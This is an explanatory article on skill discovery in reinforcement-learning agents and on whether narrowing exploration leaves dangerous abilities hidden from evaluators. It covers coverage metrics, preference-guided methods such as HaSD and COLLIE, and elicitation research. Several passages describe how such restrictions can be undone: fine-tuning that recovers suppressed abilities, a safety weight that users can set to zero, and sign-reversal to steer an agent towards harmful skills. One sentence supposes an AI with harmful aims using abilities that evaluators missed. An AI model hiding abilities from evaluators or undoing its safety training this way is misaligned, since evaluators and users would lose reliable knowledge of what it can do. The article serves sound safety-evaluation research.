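# Behavioural coverage and safety in agents that discover their own abilities

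## How an agent learns what it can do without being given a task

Skill discovery is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated animal, learns a varied set of behaviours without being given a task. Researchers use it to prepare agents for tasks that nobody has chosen yet, and to find out what an agent can do. A robot that explores freely will learn to fall over and may learn to break things, so developers often limit its exploration to situations that people approve of. Companies that build language models sometimes similarly leave whole subjects out of training. An agent may be safer if it never learns a dangerous ability, but developers then don't find out whether it could have learned it.

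### A robot in a room

Suppose a small robot stands in the middle of an empty room, ten metres by ten. Its *state*, s, consists of its position on the floor, the angles of its joints and the speed of each part. At each step it takes an *action*, a, which is a set of motor commands that leads to the next state, s′. It picks actions using a *policy*, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer also supplies a *reward*, a number after every step, perhaps 1 when the robot reaches the door and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over one attempt, or episode. Until the robot first happens to reach the door, it has nothing to learn from, so it also has to *explore* by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

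Writing a good reward takes a lot of work even for one task, and doing it for every task a robot might someday face is infeasible. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) argues that another reason to do without a written reward is that, in an unfamiliar environment, it is hard to say which tasks an agent should be able to learn. Skill discovery partly answers that question.

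### Rewarding behaviour that an observer can tell apart

A *skill* is a learned way of behaving that the agent can call on. In symbols it is a policy with one extra input, π(a|s, z), where the code z is a label, say a number from one to six. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues, known as DIAYN after the initials of the title, starts each episode by drawing a code at random from a fixed distribution p(z) in which all codes are equally likely. The robot acts under that code until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state along the way and guesses which code was in force; q(z|s) is the probability it gives to the right one. The robot's reward at each step is

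log q(z|s) − log p(z)

and the discriminator trains on the same states to guess better next time.

With six codes, p(z) is 1/6. If the discriminator does no better than chance, q is also 1/6 and the reward is zero. If it assigns probability 1 to the correct code, the reward is log 6, about 1.79. If the robot enters states typical of another code and q drops to 1/100, the reward is about −2.8. The robot therefore learns to associate each code with a region or a way of moving that lets the discriminator identify the code.

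What this procedure pushes up is the mutual information between states and codes,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the code before seeing the robot, and H(Z|S) is what remains after seeing a state. The average reward is a lower bound on I(S;Z), and the bound tightens as the discriminator improves. With N equally likely codes the maximum is log N. DIAYN also pays the robot for acting as randomly as it can, since a skill that jitters has to keep well clear of the others to stay recognisable.

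In an empty box much like the room above, six skills moved apart from each other. In simulated bodies, a two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over, and a one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. In several standard benchmarks, one of the skills solved the official task, though the agent had never received its reward.

### Why the skills often stay close to home

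Two behaviours can be easy to tell apart even if they barely differ. The robot could raise its left front leg under code one, its right front leg under code two, and so on, and earn the full reward of log 6 at every step without leaving its spot. Mutual information does not depend on distance, so stretching or shrinking the state space leaves it unchanged. Endless solutions therefore reach the maximum, and training tends to settle on the easiest, which is usually a pose.

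Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, documented this on a simulated four-legged "ant", where DIAYN learned a range of postures in place. For both the ant and the half-cheetah, the state moved less between the start and end of an episode with trained DIAYN agents than with agents acting at random. DIAYN does not always produce such static skills. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported ant skills that jumped and walked in curves, but they used a discrete set of codes, whereas the posing ants had continuous ones.

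A second difficulty is exploration. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent with N skills and a perfect discriminator can earn a reward of up to log N in familiar states. In a state that no skill has visited, the reward is zero, because there is no evidence there for one skill over another. The agent therefore earns more by refining its existing skills than by visiting new states. In a maze with narrow passages, agents trained with existing methods mostly stayed in the first room and reached no further than an untrained network.

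Campos and colleagues' remedy, EDL, separates the two jobs. It first fixes a set of states to cover, then assigns codes to parts of that set, and then trains the agent to reach those parts. This worked well in simple mazes. In the maze with narrow passages, the automatic exploration stage failed, and good coverage depended on states supplied by an oracle, a program that already knew the whole maze.

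### Rewarding distance

LSD, the method of Park and colleagues, changes the reward instead. It trains a function φ that turns each state into a point in a small space, and treats z as a direction in that space. An older mutual-information objective asks the displacement over an episode, φ(s_T) − φ(s_0), to equal z. Multiplied out, this gives one term that rewards moving in the direction of z and another that penalises the length of the move. LSD throws the second term away. The per-step reward is then

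(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

which is the length of the step in the direction z points. On its own this would be easy to cheat, because φ could simply stretch its output without limit. So LSD adds a constraint: two points may lie no further apart under φ than the states themselves do. The only way left to earn more is to change the state more.

If φ is the robot's position in metres and z is a unit vector pointing east, moving half a metre east earns a reward of 0.5. Moving half a metre north earns nothing, and neither does waving a leg or holding a pose that would earn a high reward under DIAYN. Walking out and back also earns zero in total, because the rewards in an episode add up to the robot's eastward displacement from start to finish.

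Straight-line distance between states means little when the states are camera images. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) kept the reward but measured distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. It was the first method to find varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from pixels alone. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) built its method, GenDa, on the same reward. GenDa learned skills for a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions, while the earlier methods tested in the paper failed on it.

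The choice of distance determines which differences in behaviour the agent pursues, so it reaches further only in some respects. The METRA agent with a two-dimensional code runs in all directions but does not try every leg position. Park and colleagues concede that GenDa's objective favours large movements and hinders the fine, small ones needed to handle objects. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists methods that use other distances, based on controllability or language.

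### Counting what the agent has reached

*Behavioural coverage* is the share of a stated space of situations or behaviours that an agent's skills, or an evaluator's tests, have reached. For a walking robot, evaluators usually divide the floor into squares, run the agent under many codes, and count the squares it enters at least once. If our robot enters 37 of the room's 100 one-metre squares, its coverage is 37%. LSD's evaluation counted squares over 200 runs, while METRA's and GenDa's used 48 runs, each with a randomly drawn code. How much we can infer from such a sample about the squares it missed is a statistical question. In a simulated kitchen, Park and colleagues counted how many of six chosen tasks the agent completed, including opening the microwave and moving the kettle.

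Two agents can have the same mutual information between states and skills, I(S;Z), but differ in coverage. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of four skills on a grid. If each skill occupies one square of its own, I(S;Z) is log 4. If each spreads over two squares of its own, the coverage doubles but I(S;Z) is still log 4.

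The count depends heavily on which features of behaviour are measured. A floor grid gives the same score to a robot that walks across the room and one that crawls across it. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a real four-legged robot learn many ways of moving forward, so they counted combinations of average joint angles instead. By that count, their method covered four times as much as the alternatives. Measuring everything at once isn't possible, because twelve joints with ten bands of angle each already make a trillion cells.

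Even the ranking of methods moves with the environment and the features. Le Tolguenec and colleagues measured position in a maze, the position of a robot arm's gripper, and the position of a puck that the arm pushes:

| Method | Hard maze | Gripper | Puck |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 43.8% ± 7.8 | 68.2% ± 20.7 | 52.2% ± 13.7 |
| LSD | 70.0% ± 0.6 | 54.5% ± 5.2 | 63.5% ± 5.2 |
| METRA | 54.8% ± 9.5 | 68.7% ± 1.5 | 50.7% ± 6.3 |

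LSD is well ahead in the maze but behind DIAYN on the gripper, though DIAYN's gripper results vary so much across five runs that its lead may be due to chance. The percentages are relative to the best coverage that any run achieved, so a score of 100% would mean matching the best run so far, and could still leave out anything that every method missed.

Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct then Diffuse* that episode length is also a limit, because an agent that returns to the same starting point after every episode can go only as far as the steps in one episode will take it.

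### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop so that it can act on the results. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and it becomes able to write a program or explain a chemical reaction because these abilities help with prediction. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks whose results a program or another model can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, solving arithmetic problems with known answers, or doing office work on a simulated computer. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In some set-ups a model also proposes tasks, ideally ones just beyond what it can already do, and this comes closest to an agent exploring for itself.

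Researchers in skill discovery have long had the comparison with language models in mind; Park and colleagues present METRA as a step towards doing for control what pretraining did for language. Both kinds of training give an agent a wide range of behaviour that nobody listed in advance, and in both a short input, a code or a prompt, selects which behaviour appears. But the second stage of a language model's training rewards success rather than variety, and there is no floor to divide into squares to measure coverage. The largest difference is in the starting point. A skill-discovery agent begins with random weights and gains its abilities through its own exploration, so a record of that exploration is at least a rough guide to what it can do. A language model already has abilities from its data before it takes a single action, and restricting its later exploration does not by itself remove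 them.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

*Capability* is what an agent can do under favourable conditions. *Tendency* is what it usually does when left to itself or given ordinary requests. A model that refuses to write a computer virus 999 times out of 1,000 but writes a working one the other time has the capability but only a slight tendency to use it. *Elicitation* is getting an agent to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, or fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples). *Red-teaming* is deliberately searching for harmful behaviour before others find it.

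The same distinction applies to robots. Drawing codes at random shows a sample of what a skill policy does. The policy can do more when researchers freeze the skills and train a second policy to choose codes that reach a goal, though how much more depends on the conditions. When Park and colleagues tried this with METRA's humanoid, it reached its goals 52% of the time when it started from the place where it had learned its skills, but only 4% of the time from random starting places. An evaluator who ran only the second test would have concluded that the humanoid could do almost nothing.

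An agent's *repertoire* is everything it can be made to do without changing its weights, and *narrowing* is any deliberate step in training that shrinks it. The *approved region* is the set of situations or behaviours that people, or a model of their preferences, allow the agent to explore. It can be set by a simple rule, such as Grillotti and colleagues' requirement that their robot stay upright, or by people's stated preferences, as in some of the "guided" methods that *COLLIE* (2026) surveys. Grillotti and colleagues also distinguish the skills that some policy could achieve on a given body from those that the trained policy has achieved. Narrowing limits the second set without changing the first. This raises the questions of whether dangerous abilities then sit in the gap between the two, undiscovered and so untested, and how red teams and evaluators should treat an agent whose developers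 have narrowed it.

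## What it means for a dangerous ability to be undiscovered

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, give the example of a cooking robot that learns varied skills with a kitchen knife, which may include harming a person. Because the robot "lacks context about the real world", it gets as much reward for moving the blade towards a person as towards a carrot. Their remedy is to ask people which of two clips of behaviour they prefer, train a model to score each state from the answers, and steer the robot's search for skills towards states that score above a threshold.

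The knife is a convenient example, although the paper uses it only as an illustration and its experiments used a point in a two-dimensional room and the half-cheetah. Suppose the approved region contains only states in which the blade is at least half a metre from any person, and the robot learns to slice, scrape and rinse the knife. Nobody has seen the robot hurt anyone, and it is about to go on sale.

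### The argument

A critic of this kind of narrowing could reason as follows:

1. Narrowing kept the robot out of a region, namely every state in which the blade is close to a person.
2. So whatever the robot would have learned there does not appear in its repertoire.
3. Evaluators test the abilities that appear.
4. So dangerous abilities that belong to the region go untested.
5. After release the restriction can lapse, because someone fine-tunes the robot, gives it new tools, lets it go on learning or combines its skills in a new way.

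Premise 5 is the easiest to support. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security test in which the language model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Recombination is just as plausible for robots. *A Toolkit for Encouraging Safe Diversity in Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, 2023) describes a high-level policy that decides which learned skill to use and for how long, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) points out that two abilities can combine to produce a third that neither gives alone.

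Premise 3 is too strong because evaluators also work from lists of abilities they fear, and anyone testing a kitchen robot would think of the knife. The problem remains for dangers that nobody thought to list. Barnett and Thiergart add that arguments for a system's safety often assume that an ability it did not show in tests is unlikely to cause harm. Assuming the opposite would be just as wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists.

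Most of the difficulty is in premise 2. Evaluators see only a sample of an agent's repertoire, so "does not appear" may mean that the robot never acquired the ability, or that it has the ability and hasn't shown it. If the robot never acquired the ability, it is safe for now and has no dangerous ability to go untested in premise 4, though we don't know how easily it could learn one. If it has the ability but hasn't shown it, it is already dangerous, and a lapse after release only makes the danger easier to reach. The critic can't use "never acquired" in premise 2, where the restricted exploration makes it plausible, and then switch to "not shown" in premise 4.

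Watching the robot doesn't settle which meaning is right. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that an ability hidden in a model and one missing from it can look identical if we compare only what the model demonstrates. The two meanings cover at least five situations, which call for different tests. An evaluator might put a padded dummy in the kitchen, draw 48 skill codes at random, run each once from the conditions in which the robot learned it, and count how often the blade touches the dummy. The count could be zero in all five situations.

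### Acquired and usable, but untested

Restrictions can fail to keep out dangerous abilities. In the method of Hussonnois and colleagues, the robot explores while the preference model is still learning, so early on it can enter states that people would reject. Suppose it learned a wide swing of the knife in one of those states, and one code in 500 still produces it. A test with 48 random codes will miss that code about 91% of the time. The evaluator would then report no contact, but a customer who used that code would still trigger the swing.

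In this case, a wider search would find the ability without changing the weights. The evaluator could try more codes and put the dummy in more places. For language models, *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses one model to design families of tasks that map what another can do. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) queries a decision-making agent through a simulator to work out when each of its capabilities applies and what effects it has, but describes those effects in a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no term for the blade touching a person, the description of the swing will leave out what makes it dangerous.

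### Acquired and suppressed

Now suppose the developers noticed the swing and trained the robot not to do it. With every code, the robot stops short of the dummy, wherever the evaluator puts it, so the wider search also finds nothing, even though the weights may still support the swing.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that fits this case. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, where "trying" means that doing that thing is the best explanation of its output. They argue that training on human preferences leaves the ability mostly intact but changes how often the model tries to use it. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish failing from not trying, so a robot that turns away from the dummy gets the same zero as one that swings and misses. *Capabilities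 Ain't All You Need* (2026) finds that many tests of what AI systems tend to do similarly fail to separate tendency from capability or from refusal.

The evaluator therefore has to get the robot to try. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods: prompting a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained to follow instructions but has no safety training, and fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. With the robot, the evaluator could test a copy saved before the corrective training, or show the current robot a demonstration with a foam blade. If the swing comes back after one demonstration, the robot probably had it all along. Harding and Sharadin treat recovery after so little training as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

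They also raise a harder case, in which training works so well that no prompt could ever make a model try to use a dangerous ability. We would probably say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might succeed if it did try. That seems right for a robot whose weights nobody can change, but not for one that its buyers can retrain. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought hidden abilities out of models long after release.

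### Acquired through general learning

A robot may be able to bring a knife blade close to a person even if it never did so during training. Suppose it practised gripping a knife at a chopping board and, separately, practised handing a spoon to someone who was moving about. If the handing-over skill works with whatever is in the gripper, the robot can also bring the knife to a person. The ordinary test of that skill misses this because it starts with a spoon in the gripper.

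An undiscovered dangerous ability may be usable or suppressed, like any other. The training records of a robot with a suppressed swing contain the swing and the later training against it, whereas the records for an undiscovered ability contain neither the behaviour nor any training against it. The undiscovered case is especially misleading because a developer who checks the records will find that the restriction held perfectly, and may conclude that the ability is absent. Language models have more scope for undiscovered abilities than robots do, because of their pretraining.

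To check whether the robot already has the ability or would still have to learn it, the evaluator can put a foam knife in the gripper and run the handing-over skill without further training. If the robot reaches the dummy reliably, it already had the ability.

### Absent but cheap to acquire

Suppose instead that the knife's extra length makes the robot miss the dummy, but 200 practice attempts would correct the error. The ordinary test records zero contact, and this time the robot can't hit the dummy. Hitting it is an acquirable capability, which the agent lacks but could gain with a small, stated amount of further training or tools.

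The amount of training has to be stated because "absent" is otherwise too broad. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This makes it unclear how to classify an ability that returns after a single training example, and it groups one that takes 200 examples with one that takes a million. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, prefer to ask what a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Asking what it could produce at all is little help, because a language model gives many text sequences a nonzero probability. In their scheme, some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some are rare but appear if we sample often enough, and some require a series of unlikely steps. Where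 a behaviour falls depends on the model, how we sample from it, how we score it and how much computation we use.

An acquirable ability is hard to tell from a suppressed one because both start with zero performance and improve with training. They differ in how much the training has to supply. In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a learner already has a set of candidate rules and only needs to find out which one applies. With eight candidates, a single well-chosen example can remove all log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. In another, the learner has to encounter n separate concepts, drawn at random, before it can do the task. That takes about n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples on average, or 72 for 20 concepts.

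They turn this into a measurement called excess description length, or EDL. For each new training example i, they record the model's loss ℓᵢ, its surprise at the correct answer, just before it trains on that example. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, L, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Suppose the finished model's loss is 0.5 bits. A model that only needed a hint might have losses of 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an EDL of 2.5 bits. A model that had to learn the task might have losses of 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, which gives an EDL of 7.5 bits. For the robot, the correct answers would be the motor commands in a demonstration.

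In real language models the gap is much wider. *Bits That Count* found that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that one example is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. These results suggest that the amount of training needed is a promising test of whether a model already had an ability, but a single drop in loss can mislead. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model often learns the expected answer format first, and that this quick gain is little evidence of whether it can do the task.

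### Absent and costly to acquire

Finally, suppose the robot has no sensor that can locate a person. It would need a new camera and months of practice to learn to hit one. The ordinary test again gives a result of zero, and in this case the result is about as reassuring as it looks.

To distinguish this case from one in which the ability takes little practice to acquire, the evaluator has to run the full stated number of practice attempts. If 200 attempts with the dummy produce no improvement, the robot can't acquire the ability in 200 attempts of that kind, but it might in 2,000, or in 200 with a better teacher. Barnett and Thiergart point out that fine-tuning can draw out only abilities for which people have training examples, so it would not reveal a kind of attack that no human has thought of. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes the general point that behavioural tests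 can set a lower limit on what a model can do but cannot by themselves show that it lacks an ability. The amount of practice needed can also fall suddenly. If the manufacturer adds a camera and person-tracking software so that the robot can serve at table, the robot may then need little practice to acquire the ability, even though nobody has trained it to do anything new with the knife.

### The case for never learning it

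The strongest defence of narrowing is that nobody can misuse an ability the robot never learned. Training the robot to refuse leaves the ability in its weights, where a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning may bring it back. Harding and Sharadin note that even fine-tuning with no hostile purpose easily undoes preference training. An attacker who wants an ability the robot lacks has to teach it, which takes examples, equipment and skill. Donoway and colleagues describe this barrier as "higher and more predictable" than the barrier to recovering a hidden ability, and its predictability helps developers plan.

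Narrowing also guards against a danger that better testing may not. Barnett and Thiergart worry that an AI system with harmful aims might use abilities that its evaluators failed to draw out, but it can't use an ability it doesn't have. The obvious alternative is for developers to let the robot learn to attack people, so that evaluators can measure how well it does so, and then train it to stop. That looks worse, because the robot would still have the ability, though suppressed.

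Someone who defends narrowing this way can accept premise 1 and read premise 2 as "never acquired". The dangerous abilities in premise 4 then don't exist yet, though what it would take to acquire them is still unmeasured. Premise 3 remains a problem because evaluators who test only the behaviours that appear cannot tell whether the defence applies to a particular robot. The defence fails if the robot can already pass someone a knife the way it passes a spoon. Premise 5 also stands, but whoever lifts the restriction now has to provide the missing training. Narrowing may have delayed the danger by only an afternoon if that training takes 200 attempts with a dummy, but the protection is substantial if it takes a new sensor and months of practice.

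## Letting human preferences decide where an agent explores

A developer could keep the kitchen robot safe with a rule about the distance between the blade and a person, but other preferences are harder to write down in advance. Most people would object to a humanoid robot that carries a glass of water on its back, but few would think to forbid it. In several methods, people therefore judge what the agent does while it is still learning, and its exploration is steered towards behaviour that a model of their judgements scores highly. How well this keeps the agent to behaviour people approve of depends on the model, which learns from behaviour the agent has already tried.

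### From choices to an approved region

Controlled Diversity with Preference, or CDP, the 2023 method of Hussonnois and colleagues, began this line of work. An earlier method had used preferences to pick skills out of recorded data, whereas CDP asks for them while the skills are still developing. When a person compares two clips, the preference model adds up its scores r̂(s) for the states in each clip to get totals R₁ and R₂, and predicts the choice with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

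P(the person chooses clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the scores for a clip of the kitchen robot slicing a carrot total 3 and those for a clip of it waving the knife total 1, the model predicts a 0.88 probability that the person will choose the carrot clip. If the totals are equal, the probability is 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. Each choice records only which clip the person preferred, so the model can't learn from it that both clips are unacceptable.

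CDP rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold β. CDP then looks for skills only in the approved region, which is every state with r̂(s) ≥ β. It assigns and learns skills there in the same way as Campos and colleagues' EDL.

Raising the threshold β restricts an agent to a tighter region, but it can also push the agent into harder behaviour that it would not have learned in a looser one. In one experiment, the half-cheetah earned a higher preference score for running backwards. With a low threshold, its skills covered only short distances because these were the easiest to learn. It ran further when the threshold was high, but its skills had similar speeds. The speeds varied most at a threshold of 0.5.

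### People judge only what the agent has tried

In practice, CDP picks the approved region from the states in the agent's record of past steps, so the region can't include states the agent has never visited. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage, which would make the region match people's intentions, "may not be realistic". They address this with a loop in which the agent uses the current scores to seek out promising states, people compare clips from there, and the model updates its scores. The agent also gets a bonus for entering states it has rarely visited.

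The first experiment, in a two-dimensional room, assumed ideal coverage and a perfect judge. CDP's skills all went to the corner the judge favoured, while EDL's spread over the whole room. In a second experiment without these assumptions, CDP still visited the favoured corner more than two other exploration methods did, including one that used the same learned preferences.

The loop corrects scores that are too high more reliably than scores that are too low. If the model scores a bad state too high, the robot goes there, people see the clip and reject it, and the score falls. If the model scores an untried state too low, the robot tends to stay away, so nobody sees a clip that could correct the score. The bonus for rarely visited states makes a visit more likely but does not guarantee one. After training, a state outside the approved region may be one that people rejected or one that nobody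 has ever seen, and the threshold treats both alike. An evaluator should distinguish them, because the agent's record contains examples of the rejected behaviour but nothing about the unseen states.

Other work on learned rewards shows the same dependence on visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small grid world in which people usually preferred clips of a reference policy that visited only some of the useful squares. Standard preference fitting gave those squares very high rewards, and the resulting agent did not explore alternatives that might have been better. The remedy was to keep the reward model optimistic about everything else. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour instead of from comparisons, the error guarantees depend on how often the agent visited each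 state. Language models have a similar problem. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), their reward models are especially uncertain about inputs far from the training data, and even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements.

CDP can also use the preference model to determine which differences between skills count. The network that tells skills apart then takes only the features in the preference model's last hidden layer as input. With these features, the half-cheetah learned to run backwards at various speeds, whereas with the raw state it learned nothing relevant. But if people's choices never depended on how the kitchen robot grips the knife, that layer is unlikely to represent the grip, so the robot would get little reward for trying different grips.

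### Judging the whole path

CDP approves destinations, and a skill can cross a hazard on the way to an approved destination. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, observed CDP's skills doing this. Their own method, HaSD, scores every step instead. It adds a preference reward r_H, which it also learns from pairs of clips, to the distance reward of LSD:

r = α r_H + (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

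The number α sets how much the preferences count, and the HaSD experiments used α = 0.2. Suppose the robot moves half a metre in the direction of z, which earns 0.5, and the preference model scores the step −1 because it enters a hazard. With α at 0.2 the total is 0.3, so the robot still gains by taking the step, though it would gain more from an equally long step on safe ground. With α at 1 the total is −0.5. HaSD therefore penalises entering hazards but does not forbid it, whereas methods with hard safety constraints try to keep a measure of unsafe behaviour below a fixed limit.

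HaSD also begins with α at 0, so the agent at first explores for distance alone. An untrained agent does so little that the model would learn almost nothing from comparisons of its clips. In the simplest environment, this phase lasted 30,000 of a million steps. The agent can enter hazards during this phase, which gives people something to reject later. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real kitchen robot would have to swing the knife before people could reject that behaviour.

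The simplest environment is a circular room with four hazardous areas. The agent starts in the centre, observes only its own coordinates, and has 75 steps. A formula makes the choices in place of a person, favouring paths that travel far from the start and taking off a point for every step in a hazard. Hussonnois and colleagues drew 2,000 skills from each method. LSD's skills covered the whole room, hazards included, while HaSD's covered the safe parts well and avoided most of the rest. They also tested SMERL, an older method that first learns to earn a high reward and then varies the ways of doing so. Its skills avoided the hazards slightly better than HaSD's but covered much less of the room.

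A low hazard cost does not always show that an agent has learned to avoid hazards. In tests with five simulated robots in a square room, LSD failed to learn useful ways of moving for the car, the dog and the ant. These robots incurred little cost only because they covered little ground.

In another room, the simulated judge preferred clips in which the robot moved a box as far as possible. With every robot, HaSD moved the box to more of the room than LSD did. The preferences widened what the robots could do with the box, so evaluators should not assume that an agent guided by people is less capable than one that explored freely. If the box had been dangerous to move, the approved region would have contained the dangerous skill.

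### Putting safe skills to a new use

Hussonnois and colleagues then gave the agent a task. They trained a controller that picks one of the frozen skills, runs it for a single step, and picks again. Each attempt starts at a random safe place and has a random safe place as its goal. The controller earns a reward only when it arrives, and nothing tells it where the hazards are. The researchers ran 1,000 goals for each method and averaged the results over nine training runs:

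| Method | Goals reached | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% ± 1.0 | 6.7 ± 0.5 |
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% ± 0.6 | 12.0 ± 0.3 |
| SMERL, learned preferences | 68.9% ± 4.1 | 3.9 ± 1.2 |
| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% ± 4.0 | 9.5 ± 2.0 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% ± 3.3 | 23.9 ± 7.2 |

HaSD was a good compromise between success and safety. Its success rate was one percentage point lower than LSD's, and its hazard cost was 44% lower. SMERL with learned preferences had the lowest hazard cost but missed almost a third of its goals, which Hussonnois and colleagues think may be due to its lower coverage. SMERL trained on the true reward, which included the exact positions of the hazards, still had a higher hazard cost than HaSD.

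HaSD still incurred more than half of LSD's hazard cost, even though every goal lay in a safe place. During training, each HaSD skill ran under one code for a whole episode, and the preference reward discouraged paths through hazards. The controller can change codes at every step and has no incentive to avoid a hazard on the shortest route. Some of the cost may also come from the individual skills, because α was only 0.2. The experiment did not separate these two causes, so we can't tell how much danger recombining the skills added. It does show that a controller with no harmful goal can enter hazards using skills that were trained to avoid them. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) addresses this problem by learning skills from many people's preferences and trying to preserve the standards those people share when the agent takes on a new task.

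### A restriction that the user can switch off

If α is fixed before training, a developer who wants to compare several values has to collect human judgements for each one. An extension of HaSD, α-HaSD, instead makes α an input to the policy, which becomes π(a|s, z, α). It draws α at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 at the start of each training episode. The user can then choose a value when running the agent.

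With α at 1, the skills in the circular room avoid the hazards and cover less ground. With α at 0, the same weights produce skills much like LSD's, which cover the room without avoiding the hazards. This is expected, since about a fifth of the training episodes used that setting. The agent's repertoire is therefore no narrower than an unrestricted agent's. A company could sell the robot with α fixed at 1 and truthfully say that it avoids hazards, but anyone who gained access to the input could immediately set it to 0. Testers could also use the input to see the unrestricted behaviour quickly.

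Ordinary HaSD has no such input. It explored without restriction in its first phase, but later training may have overwritten what it learned then. Hussonnois and colleagues did not test whether a little retraining would restore it.

The α-HaSD paper warns that negative values of α reward the agent for whatever people dislike and lead it to discover skills contrary to human values, so it recommends that developers keep α positive. Giving a negative value to a finished agent would probably not make it use harmful skills, because the agent handled untried values between 0 and 1 well but failed on values outside the range it had trained on. But someone who can run the training could reverse the sign and use the preference model, which was built to keep the agent safe, to steer it towards harmful skills.

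### How many judgements it takes

A preference model trained on too few human judgements may not narrow the range of skills an agent learns. When Hussonnois and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons in the circular room, HaSD's skills matched the preferences less closely. With 40 comparisons, they matched no better than the skills learned by LSD, which used none. A developer might still describe such an agent as trained on human preferences, but an evaluator would be wrong to infer from this that its repertoire had been narrowed.

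Few real people were involved. For one experiment, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour, or one every two and a half seconds, by looking at pictures of the agent's path. They trained a preference model on these comparisons and used it in place of a person while training α-HaSD. The results were similar to those with the formula, though noisier. This suggests that the method can work despite human inconsistency when the people know the task well and can see the hazard in the picture. It is weaker evidence that the method would work when people unfamiliar with the task watch a robot with many joints.

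Two methods from 2026 get more out of each judgement by dropping comparisons. In *COLLIE*, a person labels a single clip good, neutral or bad, and most tasks need only 40 labels. COLLIE trains no separate preference model. It already has a map φ of the states, as in METRA, in which states that are a few steps apart lie close together. For each new state it finds the distance on this map to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, and computes a weight

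w(s) = (exp(−d_neutral) + 2 exp(−d_good)) / (exp(−d_bad) + exp(−d_neutral) + exp(−d_good))

which runs from 0 near bad examples to 2 near good ones. It then multiplies the reward for travelling by w(s), so the agent gains little by moving through a bad area. The multiplication matters. When the researchers added w(s) to the reward instead, the score on one task with four large holes in the floor fell from 1,149 to 354.

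That score, safe state coverage, adds one point for each safe square that the skills enter and subtracts one for each unsafe square. On a task in which a simulated ant may only go north, COLLIE scored 1,333 and unrestricted METRA scored −1,426. The score suits a developer who wants safe skills, but an evaluator also needs separate counts of safe and unsafe squares. An ant that enters 100 safe squares and 40 unsafe ones gets 60 points, the same as an ant that enters only 60 safe squares. In a task that confined the ant to a circle, about a fifth of the squares that COLLIE's skills entered were unsafe. Five runs with real human labels scored 361 on that task, compared with 362 for simulated labels.

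COLLIE also tries to cover more of the agent's behaviour by asking people about the clips that differ most from those already labelled. This makes people more likely to see unusual behaviour, though still only behaviour that the agent has produced. On the task with holes, COLLIE scored 1,149 when it chose clips this way and 634 when it chose them at random.

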